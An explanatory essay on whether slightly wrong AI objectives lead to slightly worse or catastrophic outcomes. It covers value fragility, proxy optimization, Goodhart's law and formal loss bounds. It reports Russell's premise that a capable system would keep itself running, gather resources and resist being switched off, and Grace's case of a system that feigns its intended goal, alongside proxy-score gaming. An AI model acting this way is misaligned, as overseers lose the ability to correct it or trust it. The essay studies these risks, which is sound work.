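# Whether Slightly Wrong AI Goals Lead to Slightly Worse or Catastrophic Outcomes

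## Whether a slightly wrong goal leads to a slightly worse world

Engineers build most AI systems around an objective, meaning a score, a reward or a set of rated examples that marks some results as better than others. The objective rarely matches exactly what its makers intended, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how much a small mismatch matters. Pessimists think a powerful enough system will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out, so a small error in the goal can ruin the world. Optimists think small errors do small harm, as they usually do when a firm hires someone whose priorities differ a little from its own.

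The question matters because nobody can write down everything people value, and a system that learns values from a finite set of examples will get some of them wrong. If the pessimists are right, a powerful system with a nearly correct goal may be about as dangerous as one with an arbitrary goal. The optimists' view implies that builders have a margin for error and need to find out how large it is.

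### Basic terms

A *near miss* is a goal that closely resembles the intended one but differs from it in some respect. The *true goal* is what the people concerned actually value. It is usually too complex to write down, so they use a *proxy goal*, the goal or score that a system pursues instead. In schools, for example, parents and teachers care about education, but the authorities measure test scores. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth grants that proxies help people make decisions when the true goal is too complicated to measure, and he asks when maximizing a proxy does harm.

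An *unrepresented dimension* is something people value that the proxy goal omits. For example, a person might use their step count as a proxy for health, but the count doesn't include sleep. If they give up an hour of sleep to take a walk, their count still goes up.

*Optimization strength* is how far a system can push the world, or its own outputs, towards whatever scores highest on its goal. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off, and a cleverer one might also open and close the windows. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace extends the series to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) All of these machines have the same goal, but only the last has enough optimization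 strength to be frightening.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. Neth gives the example of a university department that tries to maximize its number of publications. At first this helps, because people who write more papers also get more research done. But time is limited, so the staff eventually publish many variations on the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Part of the danger is that the proxy goal and the true goal improve together at first, so a department that looked only at its first few years would conclude that the target was working.

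### A future that lacks only boredom

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. He claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. The system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

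His main example is a mind that has nearly all of human value and lacks only boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing again and again. It would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time, as far out into space as it could reach. By human standards, every moment would be excellent but the whole would be close to worthless, because people also care that one moment differs from the next.

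Yudkowsky adds two more omissions. A mind might value the feelings people enjoy without valuing what those feelings are about, and so fill the future with the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without any real discoveries or friends. Or a mind might value everything except conscious experience, and make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though he says he does not know whether this is possible. He claims only that more than one omission is fatal, not that all are, and that this is enough to make value fragile. Later writers have generalized this into the thesis of *value fragility*, which holds that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when someone optimizes each of them to the extreme.

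Yudkowsky rejects the objection that a superintelligent mind would notice that endless repetition is foolish and correct itself. He argues that a mind can judge its goal to be mistaken only by some criterion, and that the criterion by which endless repetition is a mistake exists in human brains. A mind without that criterion has nothing to prompt a correction. He also disputes the claim that any successful mind must come to dislike repetition. A system that maximizes a fixed score has reason to try new options only as long as the search is likely to find something better. After that, it does best to repeat the best option it has found. Human boredom also makes people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution.

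He would welcome a future very different from the present, even a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could not understand. But he argues that the wish for such a future is itself a human value, and that a mind without it has no reason to create those beings.

Yudkowsky writes that the full argument rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts for the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he is only delivering the conclusion. The essay itself offers thought experiments, each with a mind in charge that lacks a whole component of human value and has no practical limits. They make it believable that an omission can be ruinous under those conditions, but they provide very little evidence about a mind that values novelty a bit less than people do.

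### Variables that the objective leaves free

An AI system's objective may depend on only some of the variables that describe the world. A system that optimizes such an objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", wrote Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

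Neglected variables can go to extremes rather than simply drift because variables tend to draw on the same limited supply of money, time, land or energy. Suppose a planning program scores a city's roads on travel time alone. Felling a row of trees to widen a street improves the score by saving a few seconds, and the loss of the trees does not count against it. The same holds for the next row, so the program would keep widening streets until the trees are gone or more lanes no longer save time. A variable that does not compete with the score for anything would not be pushed to an extreme in this way, which is one good reason for Russell to say "often".

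The longer extract from the statement, on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford, contains another premise. Russell argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task. This premise matters because people who saw the trees disappearing could otherwise switch the program off. If it holds, the system may have a reason to stop them, and Russell accordingly speaks of an "irreversible impact on humanity".

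Russell later made a stronger claim than his 2014 argument supports. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he writes that a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly are enough to "assure catastrophe". The 2014 argument shows that variables left out of an objective often end up at extreme values, but it doesn't establish which variables will be left out or how far each can fall. Russell thinks the problem can be solved, and he wants researchers to give up fixed objectives and build machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

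### The reply that small differences may do little harm

Grace, who had raised the same doubt in 2019, questions whether omissions are the errors to worry about, though she does not dispute that they can be disastrous. She reads Yudkowsky's essay as showing that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, which she considers an odd sense of "fragile" that implies little about smaller errors. She argues that a system trained on a lot of data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong than to miss one entirely, much as programs that generate faces rarely leave out the nose.

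She also questions whether there is a single correct set of human values. People would probably differ somewhat in their values even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and a long-run future governed by an AI system whose goal fell within it would be no worse, in expectation, than one governed by some other human being's values. She concludes that an argument for doom needs more than the premise that builders cannot match human values perfectly. It must also establish that they will not get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is.

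One pessimistic objection to the point about regions is that if someone else optimized the future to the extreme, the result might be nearly worthless by your standards, even if they were a human with values much like yours. Grace anticipates this objection and says that, if it is true, people have a more general problem than AI. Her answer is fair, but the danger remains, because a sufficiently powerful AI system might be able to optimize the whole future for its own values, which no human can do today.

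Grace also concedes that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goal while it waits for the freedom to pursue another. Its real goal could then be almost anything, so this would not be a case of a slightly wrong goal, and her argument for optimism does not cover it.

### Two yardsticks

People disagree partly because they measure loss against different baselines. *Loss against the best* is how much worse an outcome is than the best achievable one, and *loss against today* is how much worse it is than the present, both judged by the true goal. A civilization that abolished disease and poverty but achieved only a hundredth of the value it could have would have a nearly total loss against the best but no loss against today.

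Neth illustrates this with a small numerical model. The true goal is the sum of two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best achievable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty, for a total of 4.25.

| Starting point (happiness, beauty) | Total at the start | Total at the end | Loss against the best | Change against today |
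|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.39 | worse by 1.75 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.39 | better by 0.25 |

The error, the optimizer and the final state are the same in both rows, and so is the loss of over a third of the achievable value. Whether the system has left people worse off than before depends entirely on how well off they were when it started. People who start out badly off can gain from a badly flawed goal, even one that destroys something they care about.

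Yudkowsky's claim is about as strong as it could be on both measures, since a future with almost nothing of worth is far worse than both the best possible future and the present. Many similar arguments conclude only that the future would fall far short of the best. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), for instance, starts from the thesis of "no easy eutopia", that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best ones. This thesis is compatible with a future that nearly everyone alive would prefer to the present. Forethought also warns against inferring that a narrow target will be missed. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight.

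Grace mostly asks whether a future with slightly misaligned AI would be worse than what people should expect without it. That baseline is close to today's world, but the world would keep changing without AI. She briefly allows that a future with slightly misaligned AI could still be a huge loss compared with one that followed your own values exactly. So Grace and a pessimist could both be right, because a near miss could forfeit most of what was possible and still let life go on about as well as before.

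### Three questions for every case

Whether a slightly wrong goal does slight or catastrophic damage depends on the kind of error in the goal, how strongly the system optimizes for that goal, and what limits the damage.

Neth separates proxies that leave features out from proxies that include every feature but combine them wrongly, for example by counting happiness and beauty equally when one matters more. He also describes proxies that track something people do not value in itself but that usually accompanies what they do value. Yudkowsky and Russell reason about omissions, while Grace expects the errors of trained systems to look more like features weighted wrongly. Evidence about one kind of error does not automatically apply to another, though people often argue in public as if it does.

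How strongly an AI optimizes depends partly on what people choose to build. The mind in the boredom example can rearrange everything within its reach, and it looks for the very best arrangement. Grace doubts that buyers will want such systems. If strong optimizers do great damage when their goals are slightly wrong, weaker ones should do similar but lesser damage, and customers will notice. She expects the market to settle on systems that get users much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits. But she adds that some of the harm will fall on people other than the user, so the market will probably favour stronger optimizers than is good for society.

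The bounds are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the goal. In the happiness and beauty model, the floor at zero keeps the loss finite. If beauty could turn into ugliness without limit, the system would go on trading it away, and even the people who began at 2 and 2 would end up worse off. Outside such models, the most important bound may be other people, who can notice what a system is doing and change it or shut it down. Grace argued in 2019 that, as long as AI systems do not take over abruptly, the outcome depends on how forcefully their errors push the world off course compared with how forcefully people can correct them. Russell's premise about self-preservation is relevant here because a system that resists correction weakens people's ability to correct it just when the error has begun to matter.

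## A goal that leaves out one thing people value

Russell argued that an optimizer will often push omitted variables to extremes, but he didn't work out when this happens or how much people lose. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned his argument into a mathematical model to address both questions. In their model, the proxy goal depends on some of the things people value and ignores the rest. The optimizer eventually gets the highest proxy score that the world's limits allow, and only those limits can contain the damage.

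### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and more of any attribute is better. Increasing any attribute uses more resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

People judge a state of the world by all its attributes, but they give a machine a proxy goal that includes only some of them. The machine then changes the world step by step, staying within the resource limit, until its score on that goal is as high as possible.

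Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value of a state is the sum of these four numbers. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

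Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. This uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and gives a true value of 16. As the system shifts capacity towards the two attributes in its goal, true value first rises to its maximum of 20, with 5 units of each attribute. The system continues past this point because its own score is still rising. It ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being, for a true value of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and in their example true value ends below its starting point whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

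### Why omitted attributes fall to their floor

The paper's first theorem is that any machine that settles on a final state leaves every attribute omitted from its goal at its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose the website's system settled on a state with some diversity left. It could remove a little more diversity, which would free some capacity without lowering its score. It could then use that capacity to increase revenue, which would raise its score. So the original state did not have the highest score available, and the system would not have settled there.

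This argument holds even if a tiny gain in revenue requires a large loss of diversity, because the system's goal gives diversity no weight. Like Russell's argument, it applies only to attributes that compete for the same resources. It also assumes that the system finds and makes every improvement, however small. A system that stopped early would leave some of the diversity in place. Neth also points out that the theorem describes only where the process ends. Predicting how quickly a system will get there requires further assumptions about how it searches.

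An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without doing any harm. In another of Neth's examples, two goods x and y can add up to at most 5, and the true value is x + 2y. A machine that maximizes y alone produces 5 units of y and no x, for a value of 10, the highest possible. The omission does no harm because resources used for x would always do twice as much good if used for y.

### How large the loss can be

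Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of true value, however low, a machine that maximizes the proxy will eventually push true value to that level or below if an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough floor. This holds for every proxy that omits at least one attribute and for every method of optimization.

The theorem depends on a condition called compactness. For every amount of value, the set of states that are within the cost limit and worth at least that amount must be compact. This set includes states that fall below the floors. A set is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. The second requirement means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below the given amount of value.

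Compactness is a natural assumption when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with some technical assumptions, it holds if the value each attribute adds per unit of resources steadily falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The millionth unit of revenue is then worth almost nothing, while the diversity people would lose to get it still matters.

The proof extends the argument about diversity. Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least the chosen amount has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the machine can lower the omitted attribute slightly, if it is not already at its floor, and use the freed resources for its goal. The resulting proxy score is higher than that of any state worth at least the chosen amount, so a machine that maximizes this score must end up in a state worth less.

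The condition "if the floor allows it" matters a lot, as Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y) shows. The machine maximizes happiness alone, 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and the best achievable total, x + y, is about 6.64.

Neth sets the floor at zero. If beauty can turn into ugliness, the floor is lower and the same machine does far more damage:

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | Total at the end | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
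|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | none | +2.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | −101.68 | −99.68 |

When the floor drops from 0 to −100, the machine gives up 100 units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness. People who start at (3, 3) end up worse off if the floor is below 2, while those who start at (2, 2) end up worse off only if it is below about −0.26.

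Neth first objects that the theorem shows only that maximizing a proxy would be ruinous if the floors were low, and they might not be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low floor among their conditions. But their claim that the machine's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", whichever attributes the proxy includes, is too strong. Once the floors are fixed, no state can be worse than the one with every attribute at its floor, so the loss is finite. The loss in their own website example is mild for this reason. Pushing diversity below zero would use up capacity instead of freeing it, because the square of a negative number is positive. The system has no reason to do so, and the loss stops at 29 percent of the best achievable value.

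How low the floor is depends on the attribute. A city can't have fewer than zero trees, but suffering can keep growing as long as there are more beings to suffer. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss farm animals, tens of billions of which live in misery every year. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being since earlier centuries. They use it as an example of a moral flaw that can spoil a society, but it also fits the model well. Farms compete on price and output, and an animal's comfort takes up space and money. Its welfare can also fall well below the point at which its life is worth living.

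### Neth's replacement conditions

Neth's other criticism is that compactness rules out any true goal with a lowest possible value. Suppose no outcome could be worse than some fixed level. Then every feasible state is worth at least that much, however low one of its attributes falls. The set of states that meet this level is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth thinks maximizing a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

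To illustrate this, he uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total of happiness and beauty to a number between 0 and 1. A higher total still gives a higher number, so the best state and the state the machine chooses are both unchanged. The machine fails people in much the same way, but the theorem no longer applies. He adds that unbounded measures of value cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

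He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that is best by the true goal has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The machine pushes all omitted attributes to their minimum, so it can't reach any of these states, and there is some loss against the best. The stricter condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. The machine then leaves people worse off than they are now, which is a loss against today.

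In the happiness and beauty example with a floor of zero, Minimal Balance holds because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds for people who start at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails for people who start at (2, 2). People could gain up to 2.39 units by pursuing the true goal instead of happiness alone, so they should be willing to give up as much as that to learn the true goal.

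Neth supports Actual Balance with the idea that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. He argues that if a university department's papers had no significance at all, no number of papers would make up for it. This is convincing for an omission like drinking water, since a city without any would be worse than today's city however fast its traffic moved. It is not convincing for ornamental fountains, because a city might well be better without them if everyone's journey took half as long. Actual Balance holds if even one omitted attribute is indispensable. A crude proxy such as a publication count omits so much that it probably meets this condition. A near miss omits very little, so whether it leaves people worse off depends on which attributes it omits.

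Neth considers it an advantage that his conditions assume less about how people measure value. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states as better or worse. The S-shaped curve doesn't affect either condition, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. But people can't tell from a ranking whether a loss is slight or catastrophic. The size of the loss depends on how the different things people value combine.

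### Sums and products

Suppose there are 10 units of some resource to divide among ten goods, and that the ideal division gives each good 1 unit. A machine has a goal that omits one of the goods. It gives that good as little as possible and divides the rest equally among the other nine. How much of the best achievable value survives depends on the formula for value:

| How the ten goods combine | Share left if the omitted good falls to 0 | Share left if it cannot fall below 0.1 |
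|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of square roots | 95% | 98% |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the product) | 0% | 87% |
| Product | 0% | 24% |

If total value is the sum of the amounts of each good, any good can replace any other, so leaving one out loses no value. If it is the sum of their square roots, which represents diminishing returns, the ideal division of one unit to each of ten goods is worth 10. Nine goods with 1.11 units each are worth about 9.49, so about 95 percent of the value remains. If total value is the product of the amounts, leaving one good at zero makes the total zero.

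The effect of having complex values also depends on the formula. With a sum of square roots, omitting one good of two leaves about 71 percent of the value, and omitting one of a hundred leaves 99.5 percent, so each good matters less when people value more things. With a product, omitting any one good leaves no value at all, so each additional good adds another way to lose everything.

The geometric mean and the product rank states in the same order, since the geometric mean is a root of the product. But if the omitted good stops at 0.1, the loss is 13 percent by the geometric mean and 76 percent by the product. Neth's example has the same ambiguity. If X = 2ˣ and Y = 2ʸ, then X and Y can total at most 20, and ranking states by x + y is the same as ranking them by XY. The best product is 10 × 10 = 100, and the machine that ignores beauty gets 19 × 1 = 19, because 2⁰ is 1. The machine therefore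 keeps 64 percent of the best achievable value by the sum and 19 percent by the product, although its behavior is the same. A floor of −100 for beauty means that Y is almost zero, so the enormous loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and the near-zero product are the same outcome measured on different scales.

Choosing between the scales requires a definition of "half as good". Moorhouse and MacAskill define it with gambles, setting the value of human extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. A future is then worth 0.24 if having it for certain is as good as a 24 percent chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. In the last column of the table, someone who accepts the product should give up the near miss for any chance of the best future above 24 percent, while someone who accepts the geometric mean should want a chance above 87 percent.

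The geometric mean and the product rank outcomes the same way, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether the near miss is better than today. Suppose people today have half a unit of each good. A machine that doubles the resources but omits one good still leaves them better off on both scales, unless the omitted good falls below about 0.0004 units. A near miss can therefore score far below the best future on the product scale and still score above the present.

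### Which formula each side assumes

Yudkowsky's claim that some single omissions are fatal fits a model in which total value is a product, at least for the goods in question, so the total is zero if any one of them is zero. If total value were instead a sum in which each good had diminishing returns and contributed no less than zero, omitting one good would remove only its own contribution.

Moorhouse and MacAskill explicitly propose multiplying factors together as one model of why a single flaw could spoil an otherwise great future. In a toy version, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, about 7 percent as much as one better than 999 in 1,000, which is worth 0.48.

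They offer several reasons to take this model seriously. Some moral views explicitly involve multiplication, such as the view that a population's value is its size times its average well-being. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many factors multiplied together. They also ask readers to imagine someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. This person is one problem away from the best life possible today, but their well-being may be closer to a typical person's than to that of the luckiest people.

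This evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish a strict product. The distribution of wealth shows how people come to have money, and the things people value for their own sake may not combine in the same way. A life with chronic pain is usually still worth living, so the example fits a formula that penalizes an imbalance better than one in which a single failure ruins everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. If it is right, people should give up many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, for a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who would still refuse that gamble after careful thought has a reason to reject the strict product.

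Optimists seldom write down a formula, but comparing an AI to an employee with slightly different priorities suggests a sum with diminishing returns. Everyday choices support this to some extent, because people constantly accept less of one good for more of another. But people make these choices when they have at least some of almost everything, and in that situation a sum and a product imply very similar trades. The two formulas give very different results when a good is close to zero, and people have little experience of that. Even with a sum, the outcome can be catastrophic if the value of one good can fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a sum in their example, and additive value is one of the assumptions under which they show that compactness holds. Grace's optimism doesn't depend on a sum, since she doubts that trained systems will leave a component out altogether.

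Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a civilization could lose most of the achievable value even if value adds up across separate places, such as planets or cities. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. If so, a civilization that missed the best uses would fall far short everywhere at once. Some of their evidence is a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence is weak, because people may remember intensity poorly and intensity isn't the same as value. Adding up value across many places limits the damage only if different places make different mistakes, and a single AI optimizing for one goal would repeat the same omission in all of them.

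The most plausible view is that a few goods multiply the value of the others, while most only add to the total. Consciousness seems to be one of the few, since most people would see little value in art or knowledge if nobody were conscious. Leaving out a good of this kind would be catastrophic, whereas losing one that only adds to the total would be sad but bearable. Which goods are missing therefore matters more than how many. Nobody has a reliable way to sort goods into these two groups, and the evidence consists mostly of people's reactions to imagined cases.

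### Protecting what the goal omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to protect omitted attributes. One is to require the machine to keep them at their present levels, so that any increase in a suitable proxy is also an increase in true value. This can be safe but unhelpful. In the website example, diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units of capacity at the start, so a machine that had to preserve them could not improve anything. It is also hard to make a machine avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.

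Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that people review the machine's work at regular intervals and give it a new proxy or switch it off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing, since the machine might destroy an enormous amount of an omitted attribute before the first one. They therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for its goal. People can then include in the proxy the attributes that would currently add the most value for the resources they use. On the website, these are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5 units. After that, diversity and well-being would add more value for the resources they use, so the designers should stop the system or change its goal.

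True value will keep rising under this arrangement as long as the machine changes the world only a little between reviews and doesn't prevent people from changing its goal. If people also combine the two proposals, they can reach the best achievable state. At each review, they let the machine trade only between the attribute that adds the most value for the resources it uses and the one that adds the least, while it keeps everything else fixed.

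Neth objects that this would require people to measure every attribute and know how much each one contributes to true value. They used a proxy because they couldn't do that. He still thinks that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm. But if people never discover that they left something out, they won't know to add it to the next version of the goal.

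## A goal that covers everything but is wrong in places

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies only to goals that omit something people value. Grace instead expects trained systems to have goals that include everything people value but get many details slightly wrong. Another theorem supports optimism about such goals. It shows that even an unlimited optimizer does little harm with a slightly wrong goal, but only under a strict definition of "slightly wrong".

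### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose every state of the world that a system can reach has a true value and a proxy score, which never differ by more than e. Let *Best* be the state with the highest true value and *Chosen* the state with the highest proxy score. A system that maximizes the proxy ends up in *Chosen*.

1. The true value of Chosen is at least its proxy score minus e.
2. The proxy score of Chosen is at least the proxy score of Best, because no state scores higher than Chosen.
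3. The proxy score of Best is at least its true value minus e.

So Chosen is worth at most 2e less than Best. If people rate states from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never off by more than 1 point, they lose at most 2 points when the system maximizes the proxy. The loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose the best state is worth 80 but the proxy scores it 79, while another state is worth 78.01 but the proxy scores it 79.01. The system picks the second state, and people lose 1.99 points.

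The proof doesn't depend on optimization strength, so the bound holds however powerful the system is, and not every error becomes a disaster under enough optimization. Today's state can't be better than Best, so people can't end up more than 2e worse off than they are now. If Best is more than 2e better than today's state, they end up better off.

Omissions can still be ruinous because they usually make e large. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being, whose combined value ranges from 0 to about 14.1. Adding the same constant to every proxy score doesn't change which state scores highest, so we can add half of that range, 7.07, to make the proxy's largest error as small as possible. The proxy is still wrong by 7.07 in some states, so the bound permits a loss of 14.1 out of a possible 20. The actual loss is 5.9.

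*Bounding Goodhart's Law*, an online post, contains a version of this proof for systems that collect rewards over time. It also shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the proxy doesn't overrate Chosen or underrate Best by much. Errors in other states do no harm. In the post's example, a system moves along a line, and the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else. One estimate places the reward of 1 at the point 0.999 instead, so a system that maximizes it goes there and earns nothing. Another estimate assigns a reward of 0.999 to the point 1, 0.001 to the point 0.999, and −10 to the point 2. Its largest error is ten times as big, but a system that maximizes it still goes to the point 1 and earns the full reward.

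The estimate that fails is nearly correct in an obvious sense, since it places the right reward at almost the right point. But the 2e bound requires the two goals to give similar scores, and goals with very similar descriptions can give the same state very different scores.

### Errors that are small only on average

In a comment on the post, Abram Demski objected that it is often very unrealistic to assume a limit on the error in every state. He thought it more realistic to assume a small average error over some range of cases, such as the plans that humans might suggest. The error could still be enormous in a few cases, such as when a system has found a way to game its own score completely.

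A small average error gives much less protection against a system that maximizes the proxy. Suppose there are a million possible plans, rated from 0 to 100, and the proxy is exactly right about all but one. That plan is worth 0, but its proxy rating is 100, slightly higher than any other plan's. The average error is only 0.0001 points. Someone picking a plan at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the bad one, but a system that maximizes the proxy would choose it every time.

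A version of the 2e bound holds for average error, but it is much weaker. If there are N states and the average error is ε, the errors add up to Nε, and all of that could fall on Best and Chosen. The loss could therefore be as large as Nε, which in this example is 100 points, the whole scale. This bound grows with the number of options, so the same average error guarantees less when a system has more of them.

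It also matters which cases go into the average. People usually check a proxy on a *base distribution*, which is the set of actions a trusted source, such as a human or an untuned model, might take and the probability of each. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze a base language model whose answers are scored by a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. They measure the reward model's average squared error, ε², on the base model's answers. They prove that for any method of choosing answers, there are cases in which it falls short of a better way of answering by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). The number C measures how unusual the better answers are for the base model. If the better way is always to give one particular answer, C is 1 divided by the probability that the base model gives it.

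With an average error ε of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in the worst case is at least 0.025 if the base model gives the better answer once in 100 tries, and at least 0.25 if it does so once in 10,000. So the same average error can cause a shortfall ten times as large when people want answers that the base model rarely gives. Typical reward models may do better than this worst case, but a small average error doesn't guarantee that they will.

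A different inequality limits the damage if the system stays close to the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contains a simple version. Suppose the proxy's error always lies within an interval of width M. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's behaviour and the base behaviour, a standard measure of how far the system's probabilities have moved from the base's, which is zero when the two are identical. Moving away from the base can then change the average error by at most M × √(d/2). If M is 1 and d is 0.02, the average error changes by at most 0.1. If d is 2, the limit is 1, which is no restriction because the average error can't change by more than M anyway. The bound doesn't guarantee that the system will do any good, since a system that copied the base exactly would also satisfy it.

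In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that a good proxy be correlated with the true reward under the base behaviour. They don't judge a proxy by its largest error, because they found that in many realistic cases it differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in unusual states. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is to minimize total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive roughly as humans do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

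Laidlaw and colleagues also looked at simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and at a language model trained on human feedback. In all four settings, the correlation broke down when a system optimized the proxy alone, and the result was worse than the base behaviour. But they chose these settings to study this kind of failure, so the results don't show how often it happens.

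### One wrong value at a railway junction

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to determine how bad the outcome can be if people can limit only how often a goal is wrong. In the model, researchers train a system, check that its goal passes some test of similarity to the true goal, and then let it optimize the world.

They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a goal, a starting set of probabilities over states of the world, and an amount of optimizing power, and returns new probabilities. At zero power the probabilities don't change. More power never lowers the expected score on the goal. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum, and the expected score approaches that maximum. The definition covers both systems that jump straight to the best state and systems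 that improve gradually. Their main example of gradual improvement is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's probability by exp(power × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

They call a goal *catastrophic* if the expected true value approaches its lowest possible level as power grows, for any optimizer pursuing the goal and any starting probabilities. They also define partial catastrophes, in which expected true value ends at or below some chosen level.

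Their simplest model has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states that the proxy may misjudge. They illustrate it with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
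| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three settings out of four, but its favourite is the crash. With a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with an equal chance of each setting, the results are as follows:

| Optimizing power | Chance of a crash, true goal | Chance of a crash, proxy | Expected true value, true goal | Expected true value, proxy |
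|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 70% | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | almost 0% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The harm depends mostly on where the wrong score ranks the crash. If the proxy rated the crash at 0.8, it would still be badly wrong, but the system would send both trains straight and people would lose nothing. If the proxy were right about the crash but rated the best setting at 0, the system would turn train 2 and people would lose 0.2. People can lose everything if the proxy overrates a terrible state, but if it underrates a good one, they lose at most the difference in value between that state and the next best.

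Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect (worth exactly 1), the test excludes every catastrophic goal only if it allows no wrong values. If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic goal must misjudge all of them and overrate at least one of the worst states. (This version assumes that people's values have at least three levels.) With 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, the goal would have to be wrong about at least 101. So the more states people consider perfect, the more errors a catastrophic goal must contain. A goal with fewer errors could still do serious harm with some optimizers, for example if it rated a terrible state as highly as a perfect one.

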